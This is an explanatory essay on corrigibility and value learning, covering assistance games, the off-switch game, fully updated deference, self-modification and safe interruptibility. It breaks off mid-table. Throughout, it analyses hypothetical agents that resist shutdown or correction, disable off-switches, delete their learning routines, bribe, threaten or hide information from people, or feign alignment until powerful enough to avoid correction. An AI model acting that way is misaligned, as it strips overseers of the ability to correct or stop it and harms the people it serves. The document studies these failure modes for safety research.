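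Designers can also make the counterfactual happen some of the time. Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse, answers questions such as what a share will cost next week. Publishing an answer can change the result. For example, a respected system that predicts a bankruptcy may cause it. The designer therefore tosses a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system later gets 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The reward therefore depends only on answers that could not have affected the world.

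The drone could use a similar scheme. It would choose a destination, and on a few randomly selected flights a person would phone the customer, ask where they are and score the drone's choice. On all other flights the drone would get no score. This works for separate decisions, but not for an agent that runs a household for years, because those years can't be repeated with the agent acting differently. The selected cases also can't be too rare. In a comment under Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano warns that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. An agent told that a one-in-a-billion event has happened may think it more likely that someone is deceiving it.

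### Questions and corrections that would never have come up

A capable agent will create situations that would not exist under its default policy. Suppose a household robot whose default is to do nothing opens a wall and finds an old painting. If it had done nothing, nobody would have known about the painting or said what to do with it. The robot can ask its owner now, but the answer counts only as evidence of what the owner would have said in a world where the question never came up.

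Everitt and Hutter describe this as losing the ability to ask for particular information. The agent can learn from the relevant evidence only if the default policy would have come across it. Feedback about situations other than the one people are in helps, because the agent can generalise from it. A default that restarts from the present could also include asking the owner about the painting, because the painting has now been found.

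The agent can ignore later corrections for the same reason. Suppose the owner would have written "plant trees on my land" in the agent's envelope. The agent starts planting, and the owner shouts that it must spare the meadow. If the owner already cared about the meadow, the shout is evidence that they would have mentioned it in the envelope, and the agent should stop. But if the owner only thought of the meadow on seeing the agent, they would not have mentioned it, and an agent that knows this keeps planting. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if nobody would have made it under the safe policy.

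To fix this, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns counterfactually but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. It then has no reason to resist such a change, much as an indifferent agent has no reason to protect its old utility function. If the counterfactual learning causes trouble, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the user's currently installed reward function. The owner of the meadow could then correct that function directly. But the agent also has no reason to protect its learning process from accidents or from other people.

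## Treating human values as a fixed fact to be discovered

A counterfactual agent may keep planting trees after its owner shouts about the meadow, because the owner would never have mentioned the meadow in the envelope. But the shout is good evidence of what the owner wants. If the agent's target were the owner's wishes instead of something the owner would have written, every remark could count as evidence, whatever prompted it, and the designer would not have to choose a default policy. The *assistance game* is a formal model of this idea.

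### A reward function that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that someone's behaviour seems to maximise. The paper identifies two faults in that technique. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want its owner to have coffee. Second, the technique assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, which is often a poor way to teach it.

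In their model, a human and a robot play a cooperative game. At the start, a parameter θ is drawn at random from a known distribution. It stands for what the human wants, and only the human sees it. On each turn, both players observe the state of the world s and choose actions a_H and a_R, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The robot's objective never changes. It always maximises the human's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of what that reward is.

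Nobody has to reward teaching or asking separately, because both players gain when the robot understands θ. In one of the paper's examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Seeing this, a robot that initially considered all values of θ equally likely would conclude that θ is probably around 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 at the true θ. If the human instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a person who understands the robot will deliberately do the task slightly worse to tell it more about what she values.

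### An honest answer and a bribed one

In this invented example, a robot is cooking for an owner who is equally likely to want soup or a roast. Soup is worth 10 to an owner who wants soup. The robot is bad at roasts, so a roast is worth only 4 to an owner who wants one. The wrong dish is worth 0. If the robot asks, the owner names the dish they want 90% of the time. The robot can also pay the owner to say "soup", which always works and subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

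By Bayes's rule, the robot's new probability for θ is

P(θ | action, answer) = P(answer | θ, action) × P(θ) / P(answer | action).

The last factor on top, P(θ), doesn't depend on the action, because the owner's wishes were settled before the robot did anything.

If the robot asks honestly and hears "soup", the probability that the owner wants soup rises to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9,

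and the robot makes soup, worth 9 on average. If it hears "roast", it makes a roast, worth 3.6. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 6.3. Making soup without asking is worth 5.

After a bribe, the owner says "soup" whether they want it or not. The chance of hearing "soup" is 1 under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The robot has lost 0.5 without learning anything, and its expected reward is 4.5. It prefers to ask the honest question, even though a wish for soup would be much easier to satisfy.

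The main argument that assistance games remove the incentive to manipulate is that the robot uses answers only as information about θ, and an answer it has forced provides none. In the report's terms, the learning process is uninfluenceable, as long as nothing the robot does changes what the owner wants.

### The same bribe with a wrong model

In the example, the robot knew what a bribe does to an answer. The table shows what happens with other beliefs.

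| What the robot believes about a paid answer | Value of asking | Value of bribing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner always says "soup" | **6.3** | 4.5 | Ask |
| It is 90% reliable, like any other answer | **6.3** | 5.8 | Ask |
| Payment makes people careful, so it is fully reliable | 6.3 | **6.5** | Bribe |
| The owner always says "soup", and "soup" is still 90% reliable | 6.3 | **8.5** | Bribe |

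The second robot is wrong about bribes but has no reason to offer one. It expects a bribed owner to say "roast" half the time, so it expects to gain nothing by paying. The error does harm only if someone else bribes the owner or the robot does so by accident. The robot then counts the answer as evidence and becomes 90% sure of soup, when it should still be 50% sure.

The third robot bribes owners to get accurate information. It has no preference between the answers "soup" and "roast", and it doesn't expect every owner it pays to say "soup". But they all do, so it makes soup each time, which is worth only 4.5 on average.

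In the last row, the robot predicts the answer with one model and learns from it with another. It is only 50% sure of soup now, but it knows it will end up 90% sure. The delivery drone with its leading message had the same problem. This cannot happen to an agent that reasons consistently by Bayes's rule, because its expected future beliefs must equal its present ones.

In an online discussion of these cases, Armstrong argued that assistance-game agents could still manipulate people. If the designer defines the right goal as "whatever the human says, if asked", and one answer is easier to satisfy, the agent will force the human to give that answer. A critic replied that this is a very odd model to write down. In a natural model, people's remarks result from preferences they already have, so the agent can't change the preferences by changing the remarks. The critic could not construct any Bayesian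 agent that behaved as Armstrong described, and thought the behaviour appears only if the designer specifies the update rule directly or places the person's preferences causally after the agent's actions.

Armstrong answered that most proposals for value learning unintentionally do one of these things, and that he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian one. He also gave an example of a consistent model that goes wrong. Suppose someone points a gun at a person and orders them to report that they are extremely happy. A sensible model implies that the person is lying, but a model in which people are perfectly rational and sincere implies that people love being threatened. An agent that learned this would have a reason to threaten people. The critic agreed that relating behaviour to preferences is very difficult, but thought this was a separate objection that Armstrong should make directly.

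The critic is right that an agent has no motive to push the evidence towards an easier goal if its designer treats values as settled facts and the agent reasons consistently. But the examples of the third robot and the gun show that this protects people less than it seems to, since an agent with a bad model of people can still bribe or threaten them for other reasons.

The discussion also covered values that a person has not yet worked out. If the agent must deliver chocolate and nobody has decided what counts as chocolate, there may be no settled fact to discover. One suggestion was for the agent to act on its best current estimate of what the person wants, including any wish for the agent to keep learning. The person may well have that wish even if they can't yet define chocolate.

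### Why behaviour doesn't supply the missing model

A designer might hope that the robot could learn the right model of people by watching them for long enough. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't settle it. What someone does depends both on what they want and on how well they turn wants into choices, and an observer sees only the combined result. An owner who always chooses soup might:

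- like soup and choose well
- hate soup and reliably choose whatever they like least
- have no preference and choose out of habit.

Every further choice the owner makes fits all three descriptions equally well if the observer adjusts the supposed wants and reasoning together. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't obviously help, because any behaviour, even an obvious blunder, fits a perfectly rational person who wanted to do exactly that. This explanation is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself.

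A common formula for imperfect choice shows the same thing in numbers. If soup is better than a roast by an amount d, and β measures how prone the owner is to mistakes, the owner chooses soup with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/β)).

Only the ratio d/β affects the choice. The owner chooses soup 88% of the time whether d = 2 and β = 1 or d = 20 and β = 10. This ambiguity is harmless if all of the owner's preferences are multiplied by 10, because their order doesn't change. But d = −2 and β = −1 also gives 88%, and it describes an owner who prefers the roast but tends to choose against their own preference. In that case, the robot should cook the roast.

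People avoid this difficulty with each other by assuming, for example, that most people usually aim at what they want. A designer can build similar assumptions into the robot, which may then learn a lot. But the robot can't check those assumptions against behaviour the way it checks its beliefs about soup.

The possibility of manipulation makes behaviour even less informative. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) proves that if a manipulator can make a person do anything, and makes them do the same thing whoever they are, then their behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. The paper adds that behaviour is less informative even when nobody has manipulated the person, as long as the observer can't tell. If the cooking robot thinks there is an even chance that a soup company has paid its owner, hearing "soup" raises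 the probability that the owner wants soup only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63, instead of 0.9.

Perfect rationality doesn't make a person's goals obvious either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when the best actions for one goal are all among the best actions for another. Suppose one kind of owner wants only soup and always makes it, while a second kind is equally happy with soup or a roast and makes soup half the time. A robot that starts with equal probabilities and sees its owner make soup once can become only 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67% sure that the owner is the first kind. If two goals had exactly the same best actions, watching would never distinguish them. The paper's remedy builds on teaching, with the human choosing actions partly to be informative and the robot interpreting them that way. The paper derives conditions under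 which one round of this reasoning recovers the best play in the full game.

### The off-switch game

Assistance games address the shutdown problem without adjusting the agent's rewards to make it indifferent to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can carry out an action immediately, which is worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. The human knows U but the robot doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this by having Nature choose U before play begins.

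Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, gives the example of a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely.

- Booking at once is worth 10 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- If Rob asks, Alice approves whenever the booking is worth at least 0 to her. This has a probability of 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

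Rob therefore asks Alice and leaves her able to stop it. If she stops Rob, it learns that the booking would have been bad for her, so not making it is better by Rob's own standard.

Alice's refusal has this effect only because it depends on what the booking is worth to her. If lightning switched Rob off 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free evidence.

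Real people press the wrong button sometimes. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random, regardless of U. So the robot waits if it is unsure enough and the human is reliable enough. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool meets neither condition, and nobody would want it to obey a toddler who pressed the stop button.

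*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a robot that estimates the human's utilities from their messages. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps the switch only when it is uncertain, and not always then.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is more willing to wait but proposes worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

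### Errors that the robot cannot doubt

The theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers whatever might be wrong with the robot. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if it doesn't. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action.

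In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot scores the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The risky action now beats the safe one for both values of θ, and nothing the human says about θ can change that. Even with the best possible instructions, the game is worth

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it as one more piece of information about θ and carries on.

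If the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9. But this works only if the robot has to pass through a point where the human can stop it. If another route is available, the faulty robot takes it, and the game is a losing one again. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes the working robots shut down too. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, and finds that the result depends on whether avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse or better off.

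A test for bad models can fail in the same way. In one proposal, the human directs the robot for a while, and the robot takes over only if its model has predicted the human's orders well. Carey imagines a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one. It sees that the human orders "that action" every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test. Once it takes over, it takes the bad action forever.

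His sign error is an extreme case, but the argument applies to any mistake outside the robot's list of possibilities. A shutdown button is meant for those mistakes. *Human Control* likewise warns that an inaccurate prior undermines people's ability to correct important errors in such agents. Carey wants a small shutdown module whose code people can verify. It should work even if much of the rest of the system is wrong, and the robot should have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks someone could build this within an assistance game, but he doesn't show how.

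Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds trouble even without a programming error. Suppose Rob believes that the hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks, but only just. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, because she misspeaks, Rob mishears or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

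0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. Good's theorem still holds, because Rob would never object to hearing Alice's answer if it could then decide for itself. But deferring means doing what she says, and with ε at 2% Rob would want to book regardless of her answer.

Rob is arguably right not to ask. With ε at 2%, only about 16% of Alice's refusals are mistakes, but each mistake loses a booking worth 45 to her on average, while an unwanted booking leaves her only 5 worse off. Neth accepts this, as long as Rob's prior is reasonable. If the prior is strange, the same reasoning leads Rob to ignore a justified refusal. Designers turned to uncertainty because writing down the right reward function was too hard, and Neth sees no reason to think that writing down the right prior is easier. How much an ignored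 refusal matters also depends on what the robot is doing. A wasted hotel booking is a minor loss, but Neth also considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

His other argument is that an advanced agent may not value information. Designers might want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes avoid evidence because it could mislead them. Updating exactly by Bayes's rule also takes too much computation for large problems, and an agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly will, in some situations, expect to do better by refusing free evidence. These points show that the guarantee doesn't hold for every agent, but they don't show how often it would fail for a real system.

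### After the robot has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the off-switch game also simplifies by making the human's decision the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources may disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and that Rob could read her past travel bookings to find out exactly what the hotel is worth to her. In the first hotel example, asking Alice is now worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7. Disabling the switch and reading her bookings is worth 18, so Rob prefers to do that.

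This is the problem of *fully updated deference*, described in the online article *updated deference*. People might ask an uncertain AI to let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The article objects that the AI has a better option. It can learn what they know by observing them, and then it has no further reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, when in fact they want none of these. When the AI starts making blue paperclips and someone lunges for the off switch, it infers that blue paperclips are wrong. Under the argument for assistance games, it then lets itself be switched off rather than guess between the other two, because people left to themselves will probably serve the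 true goal better than a guess would. But it could also resist, find out which colour people like, and then fill the universe with red paperclips.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Russell replied that the AI in the example is certain of something false. He said this could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. If the prior allows for the truth, the AI keeps learning, acts cautiously and asks permission. He added that even a prior that excludes the truth may do little harm. If the AI maximises a slightly wrong function and people get 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably still far better off than they would be by themselves. He saw no objection to the AI continuing to observe as long as this is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the AI has a reason to ask first.

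Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people now know how to state to leave the AI's average goal far from human values when the evidence runs out. If someone found a perfect rule, the AI would be safe, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

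Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. That seems right, and it makes fully updated deference largely the same problem as Carey's sign error. If the robot's prior includes the truth and its model of people is accurate, it stops deferring because it knows what they want, and losing control of it does little harm. If the prior excludes the truth or the model is inaccurate, the robot stops deferring while it is still wrong. Russell's figure of 99.9% doesn't settle which case applies, because he assumes that a small error in the function leads to a small loss for people, which Yudkowsky denies. The unidentifiability argument favours Yudkowsky here, because even if the prior gives the truth a positive probability, observing people can't make it more probable relative to a rival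 explanation that predicts the same behaviour.

Learning can also weaken protections against manipulation when several people each have their own assistant. Ward considers two people who want different mixtures of two types of vaccine, each with an AI making vaccines for them. One AI can poison the other AI's user, who then can't tell their own AI what they want. An AI that gains nothing by biasing its own user's answers can still gain by preventing someone else from answering. Ward proposes that each AI assume all people have similar values. The other person's choices are then evidence about its own user's wishes, so it would rather observe them than interfere. In a comment under Ward's post, Shah calls this a temporary solution at best, because once the AI has learned what it can, it will start manipulating the other person.

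### A perfect assistant can still hide things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly, in a setting where the only problem is that neither player can see the whole world. The paper calls an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but show the human more.

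Often the assistant has an incentive to be open with the human. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where someone has turned off error logging. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging back on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the expected payoff for both is 0.5. Systems trained on human ratings can have the opposite incentive, because hiding errors earns them better ratings.

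But Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which even an ideal assistant interferes.

In the first case, the assistant knows something it can't tell the human. The human is choosing from a list of ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. It removes the ones that won't. The human now sees less of what is available but picks a version that works. If the assistant can send messages freely, or has no private information, there is always an equally good solution without such interference.

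The second concerns the assistant's evidence about values, which makes it the closest of the three to manipulation. A human has to choose between two computers with fast ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processing, but this choice won't reveal her preference, and the assistant will later have to choose machines for her. So it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. The assistant gains only if it learns her true preference, so it doesn't push her towards either answer, but it has still shown her something false to run an experiment on her. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, although Emmons and colleagues note that answering a question before each of many decisions would be a burden.

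The third comes from human error. Someone must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which is right and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is right. Suppose people make mistakes according to the formula for imperfect choice with β = 1. With the summary, the right setting is worth 4 on average, and they get about 3.93. With the manual, they get about 3.86, because they make more mistakes when they know that only 1 unit is at stake. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

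Simulations with five products, where only the assistant could see some of the qualities, gave similar results. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding no products, and one with more private information did better by hiding more. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for the human.

In each of these cases the interference benefits the human. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can still form accurate beliefs by allowing for what the assistant hides. Someone who doesn't know the policy can't do this, and would find it hard to tell whether an assistant was shortening a list to help her or for reasons of its own.

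## What the ability to self-modify adds

An assistance game treats the robot's objective and its way of learning as fixed parts of the model, as do most other designs. But a real robot's actions can affect the hardware its code runs on. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. An agent that can write software can also build a second agent to take over its work. A learning rule therefore shapes such an agent's later behaviour only if the agent leaves the rule in place.

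### An update rule that the planner does not serve

Suppose the delivery drone plans with a "home" function that gives 1 for a delivery to the customer's home and 0 for anything else. A separate routine replaces this function with the "work" function whenever customers say they are at the office, as half of them do. Suppose also that the drone can edit its own code at a penalty of 0.05. If it keeps the routine, half the flights end at the office, which "home" scores as 0, so the expected score under "home" is 0.5. If it deletes the routine, every flight ends at the customer's home, and the score is 1 minus the penalty, or 0.95. The drone therefore deletes the routine.

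An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, according to the beliefs and values it currently plans with, no available rewrite of itself has a higher expected utility than leaving itself unchanged. The drone fails this test. Passing makes an agent stable, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's values are good. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can easily pass. An agent that is indifferent to rewrites also passes, but only until a rewrite offers some small benefit.

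Other useful routines are equally vulnerable to self-modification. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that random actions usually lower expected utility, so an agent that can edit itself may stop exploring.

Designers could instead try to lock the system's code. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat such a barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to changing its own source code, it could build a proxy agent to run the modified program, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and change that. The argument concerns very capable systems, and a lock may well stop a weaker one from modifying itself.

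### The argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument that agents will protect their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) supposes that someone tries to change the robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. The robot resists because it would then play less chess.

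The argument needs four premises:

- The agent chooses actions by their expected consequences.
- It can predict how a change of goal would change its later behaviour.
- It scores the predicted futures with its present goal.
- That goal concerns the outside world, not the contents of the agent's own memory.

A future self with a different goal will usually do less for the present one, so the agent gives the change a low score.

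To support the first premise, Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences make a system lose resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. He expects a self-improving system to find and remove such faults until it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley tries to design capable agents that leave some options unranked and so don't behave like expected-utility maximisers.

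Omohundro lists three exceptions, which all arise because the agent stores its utility function somewhere in the world. A function might reward the agent for having a particular value stored as its utility function. Storing a large function might use so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. An agent in a conflict might add a willingness to retaliate even when doing so harms itself, and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. He also describes bargains, such as a very poor system accepting a marketer's payment to promote the marketer's products. The system accepts because the alternative is worse by its present goal.

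An agent can understand what its designers want and still resist them. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise U*. The agent still uses U to evaluate a proposed change to its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It might act as a U*-maximiser until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

### Three ways to value a future self

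Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each time the agent acts in the world, it also chooses the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. They assume it can make any such change at any time. This overstates what real agents can do, so an agent that makes no harmful changes in the model should also be safe with fewer options. They measure the agent's performance by its original utility function.

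One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each future step is worth 0.6 on average if the agent keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the total is ten times the average.

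| Agent | Function that scores the future | Behaviour the agent expects | Leave the function alone | Reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either of the two below | 6 | **10** |
| Ignorant | The present one | What its present self would do | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | What the changed self would do | **6** | 1 |

*Hedonistic* agents rewrite themselves (Theorem 14), because a utility function that always returns 1 gives the highest possible total in any environment, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Afterwards, such an agent may care only about surviving to keep its score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down.

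An *ignorant* agent calculates the same value whether or not it changes itself (Theorem 15). It therefore has no reason to reset its function or to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident.

*Realistic* agents make only harmless changes (Theorem 16). Suppose such an agent could adopt a new policy that acts worse, by the original function, after some possible observation. Its current policy would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other one. The agent gives every observation some positive probability, so keeping the current policy scores higher.

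*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when doing so strictly increases value. Everitt, Filan and colleagues object that the earlier result holds even for ignorant agents, because it shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, so it doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

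A designer who relies on Theorem 16 doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make its code faster. But the theorem assumes the agent knows what each modification would do. A realistic agent also protects only its utility function, and may still manipulate the evidence that goes into it, for example by tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

### Present values resist learning and future values reward steering

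If a value learner plans realistically and learns by replacing its initial utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues note. If it instead scores the future with its later values, it no longer resists learning, but it gains by choosing which values it will have.

Suppose the drone gives the "home" and "work" functions equal weight. A correct delivery is worth 1 at home and 0.4 at the office, and a wrong one is worth 0. Customers say where they are without being asked, unless the drone first sends its leading message, which lowers the utility by 0.1 and makes everyone count as being at home. The drone can also delete its learning routine, or install a function that gives 1 whatever happens and stay on the ground.

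| How the drone scores the future | Delete the routine, fly home | Keep it and listen | Send the leading message | Install the constant function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its present weights | **0.5** | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 |
| By whatever function it will have | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | **1** |
| By Dewey's F | 0.5 | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0 |

A drone that uses its current weights deletes the routine. Listening would send half its flights to the office, and an office delivery is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under its current mixture of functions. The naive agent in Cake or Death makes the same mistake, but self-modification lets the drone make the result permanent.

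If the drone scores the future by the function it will have then, it gains from making that function easier to satisfy. It can do this by manipulating the customer or by editing its own memory, and editing its memory gives it a slightly higher score.

Dewey's F avoids both results. F is a fixed function of the history, so the drone can use it now to score every future, and where it flies will still depend on the evidence. Nothing stored in the drone's memory affects F, so the drone gains nothing from the constant function. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues similarly recommend that agents optimise the predicted output of their *current* learning process.

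However, the drone still sends the leading message, and goal preservation now works against the designer. A repaired learning process would discount the message and leave the drone with 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the drone has a reason to prevent the repair. The designer therefore has to get the learning process right before the agent can prevent changes to it.

### Planning for a change of reward function, or ignoring it

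An agent can also score the future with its present reward function without trying to protect that function from change. At each step, it evaluates simulated futures with the reward function currently installed, so its behaviour changes if the function does. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after its reward function changes, remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues credit the basic idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

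Some agents take this into account when they plan. For them, the following chain gives a reason to control the next reward function:

```
action → next reward function → next action → state of the world → present score
```

Other agents plan as if they will keep pursuing their current goal even if their reward function changes, so in their plans the next reward function does not affect the next action.

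In one test, an agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects the function. An agent that accounts for this change when planning avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change when planning neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles that alter its rewards, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

This second agent scores the future the same way as the ignorant agent of 2016. The 2016 paper treated its indifference as a danger because the agent might damage itself, while the reward-tampering paper uses the same indifference to let people correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Planning for changes has another drawback if the user's reactions reveal useful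 information, because the agent may then alter its own reward function just to see what the user does.

### Interruptions that the agent cannot represent

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed *safe interruptibility*. An operator may have to press a red button to stop a learning agent in the middle of something harmful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) explains that an agent that expects rewards from the interrupted actions may learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods never learn to do this. Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and a small change makes a related method, Sarsa, safely interruptible too.

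The difference lies in how each method values the next step. Write r for the reward just received and Q for the learned value of an action a′ in the next state s′. The two methods move their estimate for the previous action towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually took next.

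Suppose a robot can walk down a corridor to a reward of 10, but half the time someone presses a button that stops it there and sends it back with nothing. It could instead take a longer route that disables the button and leads to a reward of 8. Without discounting, Sarsa learns that the corridor is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot disables the button. Q-learning computes values as if the robot will always take the best action next, so it values the corridor at 10 and the robot takes the corridor every time.

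The Q-learner accepts interruptions because its estimates don't account for them. Everitt and colleagues describe the method as optimising a hypothetical objective that ignores how an interruption affects later behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish Orseau and Armstrong's work from their own off-switch game. They study when the best policy lets a human turn the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong study when interruptions don't disturb learning.

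The method also gives the robot no way to modify itself. The Q-learning update is part of what runs the robot, and none of the robot's actions can change it. In the model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, a Q-learner follows a single policy throughout, even though its behaviour changes as it learns. If the robot could predict its interruptions and examine its update rule, it would find that the rule leads it to choose 5 over 8, and it would then have a reason to replace the rule.

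### Dropping the shutdown behaviour for 0.01

Under utility indifference, the agent can represent a press of the shutdown button and receives compensation for it. Soares and colleagues show that this compensation gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour when it modifies itself.

Suppose an agent is starting a construction project and has to write control software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or save a little time by leaving this out. In the running example, normal work is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 4. Leaving out the halt raises the value of normal work by 0.01 and reduces the value of a shutdown to 0.

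| Software | Utility without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Utility after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
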